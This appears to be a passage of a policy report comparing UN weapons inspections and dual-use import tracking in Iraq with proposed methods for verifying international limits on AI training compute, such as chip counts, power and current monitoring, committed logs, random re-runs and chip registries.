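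UNMOVIC inspectors screened samples on site and in a Baghdad laboratory, then sent them for confirmation to a network of independent laboratories abroad, including some in France, the Netherlands and Sweden. Where possible, inspectors split each sample into about four portions: two for outside laboratories, one for Iraq and one for UNMOVIC to keep.

A written record showed who had held each sample from collection to analysis, which made it harder to claim that someone had switched or contaminated the sample. UNMOVIC owned the samples and the laboratories' raw data, and it alone was responsible for the conclusions.

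Keeping a portion of a sample also allowed laboratories to retest it with better methods. In 1991 they could not reliably analyze biological samples that contained disinfectants. Years later, some of those samples tested positive for the strain of anthrax that Iraq had used in its weapons program. UNMOVIC recommended keeping samples for at least ten years, and in one passage for fifteen.

In 2003 a laboratory compared anthrax from the dump at Al Hakam, which UNSCOM had sampled in 1996, with anthrax in liquid from two R-400 bombs that Iraq had destroyed in 1991 and inspectors examined in 2003. UNMOVIC reported that the strains were indistinguishable and matched the one Iraq had declared. The result confirmed part of Iraq's account but could not show how much anthrax Iraq had made.

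A negative result was less informative, because an inspector might have missed the contaminated surface or Iraq might have cleaned it. Positive readings could also mislead, since portable detectors sometimes reacted to ordinary industrial chemicals.

### Computer searches and translation

UNMOVIC sent computer specialists with some inspection teams. They copied files from Iraqi computers and searched them for key words and phrases at the UN offices in Baghdad. The searches produced some useful information, especially about purchases for the missile program.

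A keyword search finds only the terms investigators think to look for. A search for nuclear terms could have missed a file that used only a cover name such as "Petrochemicals Project Number 3." Some files were also gone before the specialists arrived. UNSCOM regularly found wiped computers and missing records at sites where it was investigating concealment.

Translation was the main bottleneck. Interpreters needed to understand Iraqi Arabic as well as subjects such as missile guidance and microbiology, and many came from other Arabic-speaking countries. When a second translator checked a translation, the correction often changed its meaning, sometimes substantially. Checking every document this way would have reduced errors but doubled the work, and the inspectors never had enough translators to do it.

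## What could inspectors verify inside a data center?

Inspectors could count the AI chips in a declared data center and measure its electricity use with existing equipment. Workload verification, or checking that the chips performed the computation their operator declared, is much harder. Researchers have tested some methods on single chips, but complete systems exist only as designs.

Suppose an operator declares a site with 32,000 H100 chips in 4,000 servers, drawing 45 MW, which is large enough for the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier. The operator says that for the past 90 days the chips have only run finished models for customers.

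### Counting the chips

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that states could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. They would match serial numbers against the declaration and, if the manufacturer cooperated, against its sales records. Opening all 4,000 servers would interrupt the operator's business, so inspectors might open a few hundred at random and seal the ones they checked.

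Inspectors could get some evidence from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes platform attestation, in which a chip proves to an outsider that it is genuine and has current security updates. The proof depends on a secret key stored in the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by having another device answer in its place while the chip worked elsewhere.

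In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya wants cameras, sensors or guards to monitor who enters and which devices they touch, because he does not trust seals alone to stop a highly capable state. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that equipment only needs to reveal tampering, the standard the IAEA uses, rather than make it impossible.

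### Hidden rooms and the power supply

The operator might hide undeclared chips behind a false wall or in the building next door. Inspectors could trace the power cables, cooling pipes and network fibers, and compare the electricity entering the site with what the declared equipment used. If 45 MW came in and the declared equipment used only 40 MW, the other 5 MW could power about 3,600 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

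This comparison would miss smaller violations. A 1% error at this site is 450 kW, enough to power 320 chips. In 90 days, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the ban in the MIRI draft agreement begins. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which the company aims to keep the error in converting power to computation within 10%. At the example site, a 10% error could hide a run of 10^25 FLOP.

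A building's power meter also cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready only for coarse detection.

### Recognizing training from electric current

Measurements at each chip can reveal more, because training repeatedly updates the weights and inference does not. During each update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it briefly draws less power.

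In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. An outside probe is beyond the control of the operator's software, which could replay old readings from a chip's built-in sensors.

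The researchers then disguised training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with inference. The software detected three of the disguises in at least 99% of cases, even though each was new to the software. The fourth, which combined inference with low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, was the hardest to detect. The software detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

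Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work and had his software flag anything that looked different. With this approach, inspectors do not have to predict how an operator will disguise training. On one H200, his monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

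At that rate, 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but inspectors could not investigate anywhere near that many by hand.

An operator could also sabotage the recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then failed to detect any of the hidden training in one test run, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still detected ordinary training. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips were running during the recording.

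### A log the operator cannot rewrite

A probe that measures electrical current might show that a chip was running inference, but not which model it was running or why. To check the model and its purpose, inspectors would need a log of the code, data, model weights and chips used for each job.

Inspectors would also need to know that the operator had not rewritten the log before they arrived. A cryptographic commitment can show this without revealing the log's contents. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create another file that produces the same string.

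The procedure would work as follows:

1. The operator finishes a segment of work, computes the hash of its record and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the record itself.
3. Weeks later, the inspectors ask for that segment.
4. The operator produces the record in a secure room, and the inspectors' computer hashes it again.
5. If the two hashes differ, the operator has altered or replaced the record.

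If Iraq had recorded its count of filled R-400 bombs in a committed log, it could not have revised the count unnoticed. But a commitment only protects against later changes, and an operator can commit to a false record from the start.

### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors could look for false records by repeating some of the work. To check a segment of training, they would load the weights and other working values saved at its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved version. To check inference, they would give the declared model a recorded prompt and compare its answer with the recorded one.

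They would not need to repeat much of it. If a share *p* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *n* segments chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the log entries are false and inspectors re-run 300 chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The length of the log makes almost no difference as long as it is much longer than the sample. The same calculation applies to opening servers and checking serial numbers.

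Finding smaller violations takes more checks. The table uses a log that covers 10^26 FLOP, the most the example site could perform in 90 days.

| Share of the log that is false | Computation concealed | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^24 FLOP | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10^23 FLOP | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10^22 FLOP | 30,000 |

If the operator divided the log into a million equal segments, re-running 300 of them would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 200 H100s, about the minimum needed to hold a trillion-weight model during training, could finish in a little over four days. Smaller segments would reduce the work further.

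The 95% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The inspectors choose segments at random after the operator has committed to the log.
- The segments are equal in size, so 1% of the segments represents 1% of the computation.
- Re-running a false segment always exposes it.
- The log includes every computation the chips performed.

If re-running exposed only half of the false segments, the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 would fall to 78%. The final assumption matters most, because inspectors cannot select work that is not in the log. If an operator recorded all its customer traffic honestly but left out a secret training run, inspectors could re-run the entire log without finding an error.

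Governments also cannot use mathematics to decide how much undetected cheating to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about tolerable uncertainty. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site inspections.

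### Why honest repetitions can differ

Two runs of the same program can give slightly different results even if nobody has tampered with either, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

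AI chips split large sums among many processing units, and the order of addition can depend on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. A different order can slightly change the result. Even a tiny change can affect which word a language model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. If inspectors tolerate such differences, a cheater could use them to hide something.

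Cankaya proposes recording every setting that affects the order. Most of these settings stay fixed while a model serves customers. Only the number of requests processed together keeps changing, and the operator can log that as a single number each time. His software reproduces the rounding for a small language model but is not yet efficient.

Hardware faults and software bugs would still cause some mismatches. If 0.1% of honest segments failed to match, a sample of 300 would contain at least one failure 26% of the time. Inspectors could not treat one mismatch as proof of cheating, and a cheater could blame a real violation on a malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors first and agree on how to investigate a mismatch, but he leaves the details of that procedure open.

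### Hardware both sides trust

The inspectors would not trust the operator's computers to repeat the work, and the operator would not want to put its code and weights on the inspectors' computers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a data center that both sides have verified and that can check confidential data without disclosing it. Baker and colleagues similarly call for small clusters that both sides physically secure.

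Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same advanced chip. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical impurities in its silicon without altering its visible layout. He proposes at least three small clusters inside the data center, with the operator, the inspectors and a third party each trusting one of them. The clusters would release a verdict only if they agreed. The machines that repeat the work would receive the inputs but not the operator's claimed result, so they could not copy it.

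This would require less trust but more physical security. Both sides would have to guard the clusters and inspect the optical parts that control which data enter and leave.

### Work left out of the log

To find unlogged work, inspectors could draw up a material balance for computation, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP by this method alone, the operator of the example site would have to account for more than 99% of its capacity, including time when chips were idle or broken.

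Inspectors could also monitor network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every data link between a site and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic, and inspectors could later ask the operator to show which declared work had produced any part of it. It would also rewrite unused fields in the data packets and even out their timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

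The device would make it hard to send out the results of a secret computation, though it would not stop the computation itself. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically limit hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on power lines, to less than a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years. But the same channel could carry about 30 tokens of text a second, enough for someone outside to read a secret model's answers. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

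Inspectors could also check that a machine had no room for hidden data. They would fill its memory with random numbers and quickly ask for some of them back, which the machine could not supply if it had kept something else in that space. *Memory Wipes*, a report on early tests by the engineering company Amodo Design, puts the time to wipe an Nvidia GB200 system at about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. Without the disks, it would take an estimated 43 minutes. A site could not do the full wipe often without losing much of its working time.

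### Limits on links between chips

If the operator declares that a data center runs only inference, inspectors could make large training runs impractical by restricting the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128-chip groups with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group could still receive questions and send answers, but it could not efficiently exchange weight updates with other groups.

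Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per weight, so 128 H100s running a trillion-weight model at 40% utilization could write at most about 26,000 tokens a second. Sending those tokens at four bytes each would take less than one megabit per second. In training, a full two-terabyte exchange of updates would take six months over a one-megabit-per-second link.

The limit would have to be tight. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbot services often add about 200 bytes of extra data to each token. If the limit allowed for that, an exchange would take about four and a half days. If the operator also compressed the updates a hundredfold, it would take about an hour, which a patient developer might accept. The limit could stay tight if the operator added the extra data outside the restricted group.

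Operators could still train models inside a group. A group of 128 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in about 23 days, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training of an existing model. Inspectors would need to use current probes or re-run computations to catch such training. The main advantage of link limits is that inspectors could check them by examining cables and network equipment, without seeing the operator's code.

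### What is ready, and when the rest might be

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification to require new monitoring devices in data centers as well as the mutually verified facility. Baker and colleagues think any one of their six layers could in principle be enough to verify compliance, but warn that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

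Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They are more optimistic about attaching a secure processor to existing AI chips, where it could compare a chip's memory with its declared work, and they estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. He cites an estimate that mechanisms such as meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips contained them. The total is five and a half to eight years.

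The estimates differ partly because the proposals require different hardware. Built-in meters require new chips, while Cankaya wants to use existing parts so that installation takes weeks or months. That timeline is a design goal rather than a forecast, and it depends on constant physical monitoring.

| Step | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Ready now if the host grants access, according to Scher and Thiergart |
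| Measuring a building's power | Ready now for large discrepancies, according to Ansari |
| Recognizing training from electric current | Tested on an H200 by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson |
| Limiting links between chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Hashing all network traffic | Designed; Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months for a demonstration device |
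| Wiping memory | Early tests by Amodo Design |
| Re-running work in a mutually verified data center | Needs a new facility; Harack and colleagues expect verification of data center rules to work after five years of serious effort |
| Secure processor attached to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Meter built into new chips | Five and a half to eight years on the estimate cited by Ansari |

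*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight verification proposals and finds that only three include re-running declared work, while four include checks on or near the chips.

Researchers have tested few of these methods against determined opponents. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the disguises used in their own tests, and Kimpson did not test his monitor against an operator who adapted to it. Lucid Computing plans to have one team build a system and another try to break it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends starting with a demonstration on equipment used only for inference, where traffic is simpler than in training.

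### Counting chips without recognizing danger

Even if all these methods worked, inspectors might verify that a developer obeyed a computing limit and still miss a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a technical rule addresses the underlying danger requires a separate analysis. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of testing models is at an early stage and that inspectors may remain unable to verify many important properties.

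Daley replies that a computing limit can give warning without measuring capability. A large training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. He accepts that this will not work forever, because developers can add abilities by using more computation at inference.

Baker and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach, in which inspectors first establish exactly which model, data and code an operator used, then run whatever tests the rules require on that model. This would at least prevent an operator from submitting a harmless model for testing while using another one, but it would not help if the tests missed a danger in the model.

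Inspectors might also discover a prohibited run too late. Daley points out that discovering one after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning." Inspectors could reduce the delay by spreading out their checks. If 1% of a log were false and they re-ran 100 segments a month, they would have a 63% chance of finding a false one in the first month and a 95% chance by the end of the third, which might be too late for a 90-day training run.

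### Methods that age faster than agreements

Inspection methods could go out of date while governments were still negotiating over them. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI chips and training methods would change many times in that period. Ansari adds that hardware controls are practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few companies, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the research needed to develop the controls.

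Daley proposes short, repeated rounds of testing that could begin before any treaty, in which governments, companies and independent scientists would measure what each method detects and what information it leaks. Harack and colleagues try to allow for future changes by assuming that developers can train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms will improve quickly.

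The current probes look likely to become outdated first, because the published tests used H200s and researchers would have to repeat them on each new type of chip. Committed records should stay useful longer. Cankaya would let inspectors reanalyze old records with new software, much as laboratories retested Iraqi samples years after collection. The operator would have to keep the data for that long, and would fail the check if it did not produce a record.

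## How were Iraq's dual-use imports tracked, and could AI chips be tracked the same way?

From 1996 the UN tracked Iraq's dual-use imports by requiring both Iraq and the seller's government to report each purchase in advance. Inspectors then checked that the goods had reached the reported destinations. A similar system could track AI chips in countries that import all of theirs. It would reveal much less about the United States and China, whose companies design their own chips and already own large stocks of them.

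### Two reports for each purchase

In the 1980s, governments tried to keep weapons technology from Iraq by requiring export licenses. Licensing did some good, and according to UNMOVIC, Iraq failed to obtain the large fermentors it wanted for a biological weapons plant. But officials relied on end-user certificates, in which the buyer states who will use the goods, and nobody visited that user afterward. Iraq's weapons programs had more than 200 foreign suppliers, many of which did not know what Iraq wanted their goods for.

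In March 1996 the UN Security Council unanimously approved a different method in *Resolution 1051 (1996)*. UNSCOM, the IAEA and the Council's sanctions committee had drafted the detailed rules, which appear in the Council's *Letter Dated 7 December 1995*. UNSCOM and the IAEA set up a joint unit in New York to receive every report, so governments could report chemical, biological, missile and nuclear items to one office.

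Customs officers needed precise lists, so inspectors replaced general descriptions with specifications, such as corrosion-resistant reactor vessels that hold at least 50 liters, in UNSCOM's *Plan for Future Ongoing Monitoring and Verification of Iraq's Compliance* (1995). Foreign governments had to report only the items that the lists named specifically. Iraq also had to report anything that fitted a general description, so it was responsible for reporting most of the doubtful cases.

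Suppose an Iraqi vaccine plant had ordered a listed fermentor from a foreign company in 1997. The rules called for these steps:

1. Iraq notifies the monitoring center in Baghdad, naming the supplier, the fermentor, the plant and the expected shipping date. The center forwards the form to New York.
2. The joint unit gives the purchase a unique number, and Iraq passes the number to the supplier.
3. The supplier's government files its own form before the fermentor ships. It later confirms the export, the mode of transport, the port of entry and the destination, as described in the United Nations' *Sanctions Committee Agrees on Export/Import Mechanism for Iraq* (1995).
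4. The joint unit compares the two reports and asks about any differences.
5. Inspectors check the fermentor at the border or a customs depot. Copies of the contract and shipping papers travel with it.
6. Inspectors check it again at the plant, tag it and add it to the plant's monitoring plan.
7. Resident teams return, usually without notice, to see whether the fermentor is still there and what the plant is using it for.

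If Iraq had kept quiet about the fermentor, the supplier's government could have revealed the purchase. UNSCOM had good reason to want a source outside Iraq. In UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997), inspectors complained that Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, the agency that dealt with them, often altered accurate figures that factories had given it.

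If Iraq and its suppliers' governments each independently failed to report one purchase in ten, only one in a hundred would have gone unreported by both. But Iraq could choose suppliers in countries with lax customs, which would have made it more common for neither to report a purchase. Inspectors would then have had to find the item, such as a fermentor, themselves. Under the rules, they were to presume that Iraq had bought any unreported item for prohibited purposes, and they could have it destroyed.

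The drafters also tried to stop Iraq from buying through third countries. If a government learned that goods passing through its territory were really going to Iraq, it had to tell the joint unit. If Iraq's orders for an item were suspiciously large, UNSCOM and the IAEA could ask it to stop buying. They would then recommend that no state sign new contracts for the item.

Tags remained useful after the inspectors left. *Summary of Known UN-Tagged Equipment*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's report, gives the later status of tagged biological equipment at the Tuwaitha nuclear research center. It has ten entries for fermentors, not counting a separate control unit. Searchers located the equipment in eight of these entries, including two damaged fermentors that someone had moved to an underground store. They could not identify the equipment in the other two, perhaps only because the labels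 had come off.

### A system meant to outlast sanctions

Under sanctions, a foreign company could sell a dual-use item to Iraq only if the sanctions committee approved. Resolution 1051 required only a report for most sales, though a few especially sensitive items still needed consent. The Council said that the system was "not a regime for international licensing" and would not impede Iraq's lawful trade.

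While sanctions remained in force, Iraq had to satisfy both sets of rules. The Council wanted import tracking running before it eased sanctions, because inspectors would otherwise have lost track of dual-use goods just as trade resumed. Germany's ambassador, Tono Eitel, said the system would have its full effect only after sanctions ended, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). Italy's Paolo Fulci argued that the system would then benefit Iraq by encouraging other countries to trade with it.

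Egypt voted in favor but objected that the Council had set no time limit. Russia also voted in favor, but it insisted that the system "does not constitute a precedent" and worried about how the UN would settle disputes with suppliers. Under the rules, disputes would go first to confidential talks and, if those failed, to the Council or the sanctions committee.

In 2002 the Council changed the sanctions themselves with resolution 1409, which introduced the Goods Review List. The list combined the weapons-related items tracked under resolution 1051 with other advanced technology that could help Iraq's conventional forces. UNMOVIC and the IAEA checked each proposed contract against it. If they found nothing listed or prohibited, UN staff could approve the contract without the sanctions committee, which had to decide only on contracts with listed items. The Council ended this review when it lifted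 the economic sanctions in 2003, but the reporting rules of resolution 1051 formally remained in force.

### How well did it work?

UNMOVIC called import tracking an "enormous benefit" to UNSCOM and said that Iraq had also welcomed it, because it allowed Iraq to buy some dual-use equipment for lawful purposes. From 1996 to 1998 inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use declared imports in prohibited programs. This is limited evidence of compliance, because Iraq would have had little reason to declare equipment it planned to misuse.

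Inspectors found listed foreign goods that Iraq had not reported under the system. Iraq said its factories had bought them on the "local market," meaning from private Iraqi traders. In the six months to April 1997, teams also visited sites that held several hundred pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment, though they did not say how much of it Iraq had imported recently.

The system also never had to handle normal trade. In October 1998, UNSCOM reported about 60 notified transactions over six months and had five inspectors in Iraq to follow them up. UNSCOM expected purchases to "expand dramatically" once the Council eased sanctions.

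After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending notifications. Iraq stopped sending them but continued to fill in the forms, which it handed over in 2002. Inspectors could not visit the buyers in the meantime, and Iraq rebuilt its purchasing network around state trading companies with branches abroad.

A state company used this network to buy the SA-2 engines for the Al Samoud 2 missile, with an Iraqi and a foreign trader as intermediaries. It also contracted with two foreign firms for guidance equipment, including gyroscopes and accelerometers.

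UNMOVIC concluded that the system had become less effective because nobody was checking on the ground. That explains only part of the decline, because the buyers had also evaded the supplier's side of the system. Inspectors might have noticed hundreds of engines arriving at a missile plant, but no border check in Iraq would have been necessary if the exporting countries had stopped the sales.

Iraq also bought chemical and biological equipment outside the official channels in the same years. It later declared most of these purchases to UNMOVIC, which found no evidence that Iraq had used the equipment for weapons. Under the rules, an inspector would have presumed that any item Iraq had not reported was used for weapons. An unreported import was therefore worth investigating, but it was weak evidence of a weapons program.

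### From factory to scrap

AI chips would be easier to track than much of what UNSCOM had on its lists. Iraq held over two million tonnes of sulfur, which no one could tag, and farmers all over the country used crop sprayers that could also spread biological agents. AI chips are separate, expensive objects. A few companies design most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

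| Step | Iraq's imports | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| List | Chemicals and equipment, with technical specifications | Chip models, with a performance limit to catch new ones |
| Seller's report | From the supplier's government | From the chip maker, through its government |
| Buyer's report | From Iraq | From the data center operator, through its government |
| Identification | A number for each purchase and a tag on the equipment | A serial number and a secret key in each chip |
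| Arrival | Inspection at the border and the plant | Inspection of a random sample at the data center |
| Later checks | Repeat visits | Repeat visits and remote location checks |
| Resale | Iraq reports exports | Seller and buyer both report before delivery |
| Disposal | Inspectors look for missing equipment | Inspectors watch the destruction of numbered chips |

A chip registry would hold these reports and, like a bank ledger, keep each chip on the seller's account until the buyer confirmed receiving it. The records would show how much computing power each company was buying, so the registry would have to keep them strictly confidential. UNMOVIC found that governments shared their most sensitive purchasing data only once they were satisfied that the inspectors could protect it.

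Inspectors could check serial numbers by random sampling, as they would inside a data center. If a country had imported 100,000 chips and 1% were missing, a sample of 300 would probably reveal the shortfall. If the 1,000 missing chips were H100s, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

An obvious way to cheat would be to report working chips as scrapped. If operators reported 5% of the 100,000 chips as broken and scrapped each year, 5,000 chips would leave the registry annually, more than enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An operator who shredded chips unsupervised would leave inspectors even less to identify than Iraq did when it secretly destroyed its weapons. A registry could keep every chip listed under its owner until an inspector had recorded its serial number and watched its destruction.

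### Smuggling and location checks

The United States controls its chip exports through licensing, the method governments used against Iraq in the 1980s. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have responded much as Iraq's middlemen did. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips using false paperwork. Prosecutors said that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. If each chip cost $30,000, $160 million would buy about 5,300.

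American officials can visit foreign buyers to check how they use controlled goods, but they need the host government's cooperation. UNSCOM could follow an import to any site in Iraq. The drafters of the 1995 rules noted that no other system of trade controls then had such inspection rights.

Licensing also depends on the exporting government's policy. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began case-by-case review of applications to sell H200 chips to China, after years of refusing to license chips that powerful. A registry could keep recording chips when policy changes, because it would cover permitted sales as well as restricted ones.

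The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required controlled chips to be equipped with location verification before export. Exporters would also have had to report chips that turned up in the wrong place.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 200 km away. A chip declared in Singapore but smuggled to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

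An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near the server, but a reply could be slow because the chip is far away or because the network is congested. The check also could not distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian data centers just across the strait. A thief who extracted the chip's key could answer from the declared location while the chip ran elsewhere. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would have to visit to learn whether it was broken, unplugged or gone.

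Buyers may object to the checks too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building in any such functions. Inspectors could avoid this dispute by checking the chips in person, but the buyer's government would have to let them in.

### States that make their own chips

Import tracking suited Iraq because the country could not make most of what its weapons programs needed. For example, about 95% of the precursors for its chemical agents came from abroad. Resolution 1051 also required every other state to report sales to Iraq, so in principle another government could always contradict Iraq's account.

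A Chinese data center that buys chips from Huawei has no foreign supplier, so the maker and the buyer would both report to the Chinese government. Inspectors would learn little from comparing their reports if that government wanted to hide something. UNSCOM likewise found the missiles Iraq had built itself much harder to account for than the imported ones.

The United States is in a different position because its companies design most of the world's AI chips but have many of them made in Taiwan. Those chips cross a border, so a second set of records exists. But Taiwan is not a UN member, so a Council resolution modeled on 1051 would not bind it in the usual way, and the Council would need a separate arrangement with it. The United States is also building more chip factories at home, and chips made there could reach American data centers without crossing a border.

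Inspectors could instead monitor the factories. A standard 300 mm silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 1,000 wafers could yield up to 60,000 chips, though some would be defective. If the manufacturer reported that half of them worked when 70% did, it would account for only 30,000 of its 42,000 working chips. The hidden 12,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days. Iraq had made false claims of this kind about its fermentor batches. To rule out such claims at a chip factory, inspectors would need to see the test results for each wafer and watch the defective chips being destroyed.

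Inspectors could also track the imports that chip factories depend on. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the fast memory used in AI chips. Inspectors could use reports on memory shipments to estimate the maximum number of AI chips a country could finish. That estimate would become less reliable if the country learned to make its own memory or had already stockpiled it.

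Existing stocks of AI chips are a problem even in a country that imports all its new ones. Companies had sold millions of AI chips before any international registry existed. Chip makers know who bought them, but not necessarily who has them now. Inspectors would need to start with a census, much as UNSCOM began its monitoring with baseline inspections and tags. UNSCOM was still finding undeclared equipment years after it started, even though it could search any building in Iraq.

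Old chips would matter less over time as they wore out and faster ones replaced them. But if training methods kept improving, unregistered old chips could stay useful for longer than their age suggests.

### Where import tracking would still work

Import tracking would be most useful for a country that has few AI chips, wants many more and buys them all abroad. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India and most of Europe depend largely on chips designed by American companies, though several of them already have sizable stocks. France and the United Kingdom are in much the same position, despite being permanent members of the Security Council. Such countries might accept tracking in return for a dependable supply, the bargain Fulci described to Iraq in 1996.

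Tracking would be less reliable for Russia, which also lacks an advanced chip industry but has experience buying restricted electronics through middlemen. Supplier reports would still help, because suppliers would first report smuggled chips as sales to someone else. Inspectors could look for third-country buyers that had ordered chips but had no data center to put them in.

For China and the United States, import records could supplement factory monitoring and on-site counts but not replace them. In any country, a registry would show only where the chips were. A developer could comply with every import rule at home and still rent computing power from a data center abroad.

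## How did Iraq obstruct inspections, and how did the Council respond?

Monitoring and import tracking worked only if inspectors could reach a site when they chose. Iraq often kept them out, took documents back from them, or made them wait while it moved items. The Security Council responded mostly with statements and resolutions. These worked best in 1991, when Iraq expected force to follow, but had little effect by 1998.

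### Methods of obstruction

In September 1991 nuclear inspectors in Baghdad found records of Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the records. The inspectors refused to give up a second set, and Iraq would not let them leave with it, so they stayed in the parking lot for four days, according to UNMOVIC. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* describes protests that the government staged for television during the day. At night, when the cameras had gone, the two team leaders asked the Iraqis to limit any beatings to the two of them, because other members of the team had combat training and might fight back. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the Council's president threatened enforcement.

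Inspectors lost a similar dispute in July 1998. At Iraqi Air Force headquarters, they found a record of the chemical weapons Iraq had used in its war with Iran, but Iraqi officials seized it from the chief inspector and UNSCOM never got it back. Team members had already noted some of the figures. Using these, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so it might have had that many more left in 1991.

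Iraq also refused inspectors entry. In July 1992 it barred them from the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad, where they expected to find weapons records. They watched the exits for 17 days, then left after repeated harassment and an attack on one of them. Six days later Iraq admitted a different team, from countries that had not fought in the Gulf War, but they found nothing. Since no inspector had watched the building in the meantime, they could not tell whether the records had ever been there.

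Other delays gave Iraq time to move material. During standoffs in June 1996, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane flying for UNSCOM photographed vehicles moving at nearby bases of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. A year later Iraq removed material from sites that inspectors were trying to enter. Until 1996 it also repeatedly moved shipping containers around Baghdad that held 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons.

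Sometimes Iraq let inspectors in but falsified the evidence. In 1992 it showed them what it said were the remains of 45 chemical warheads. It later admitted planting about 25 of the nose cones, which helped it hide 25 biological warheads it had not declared.

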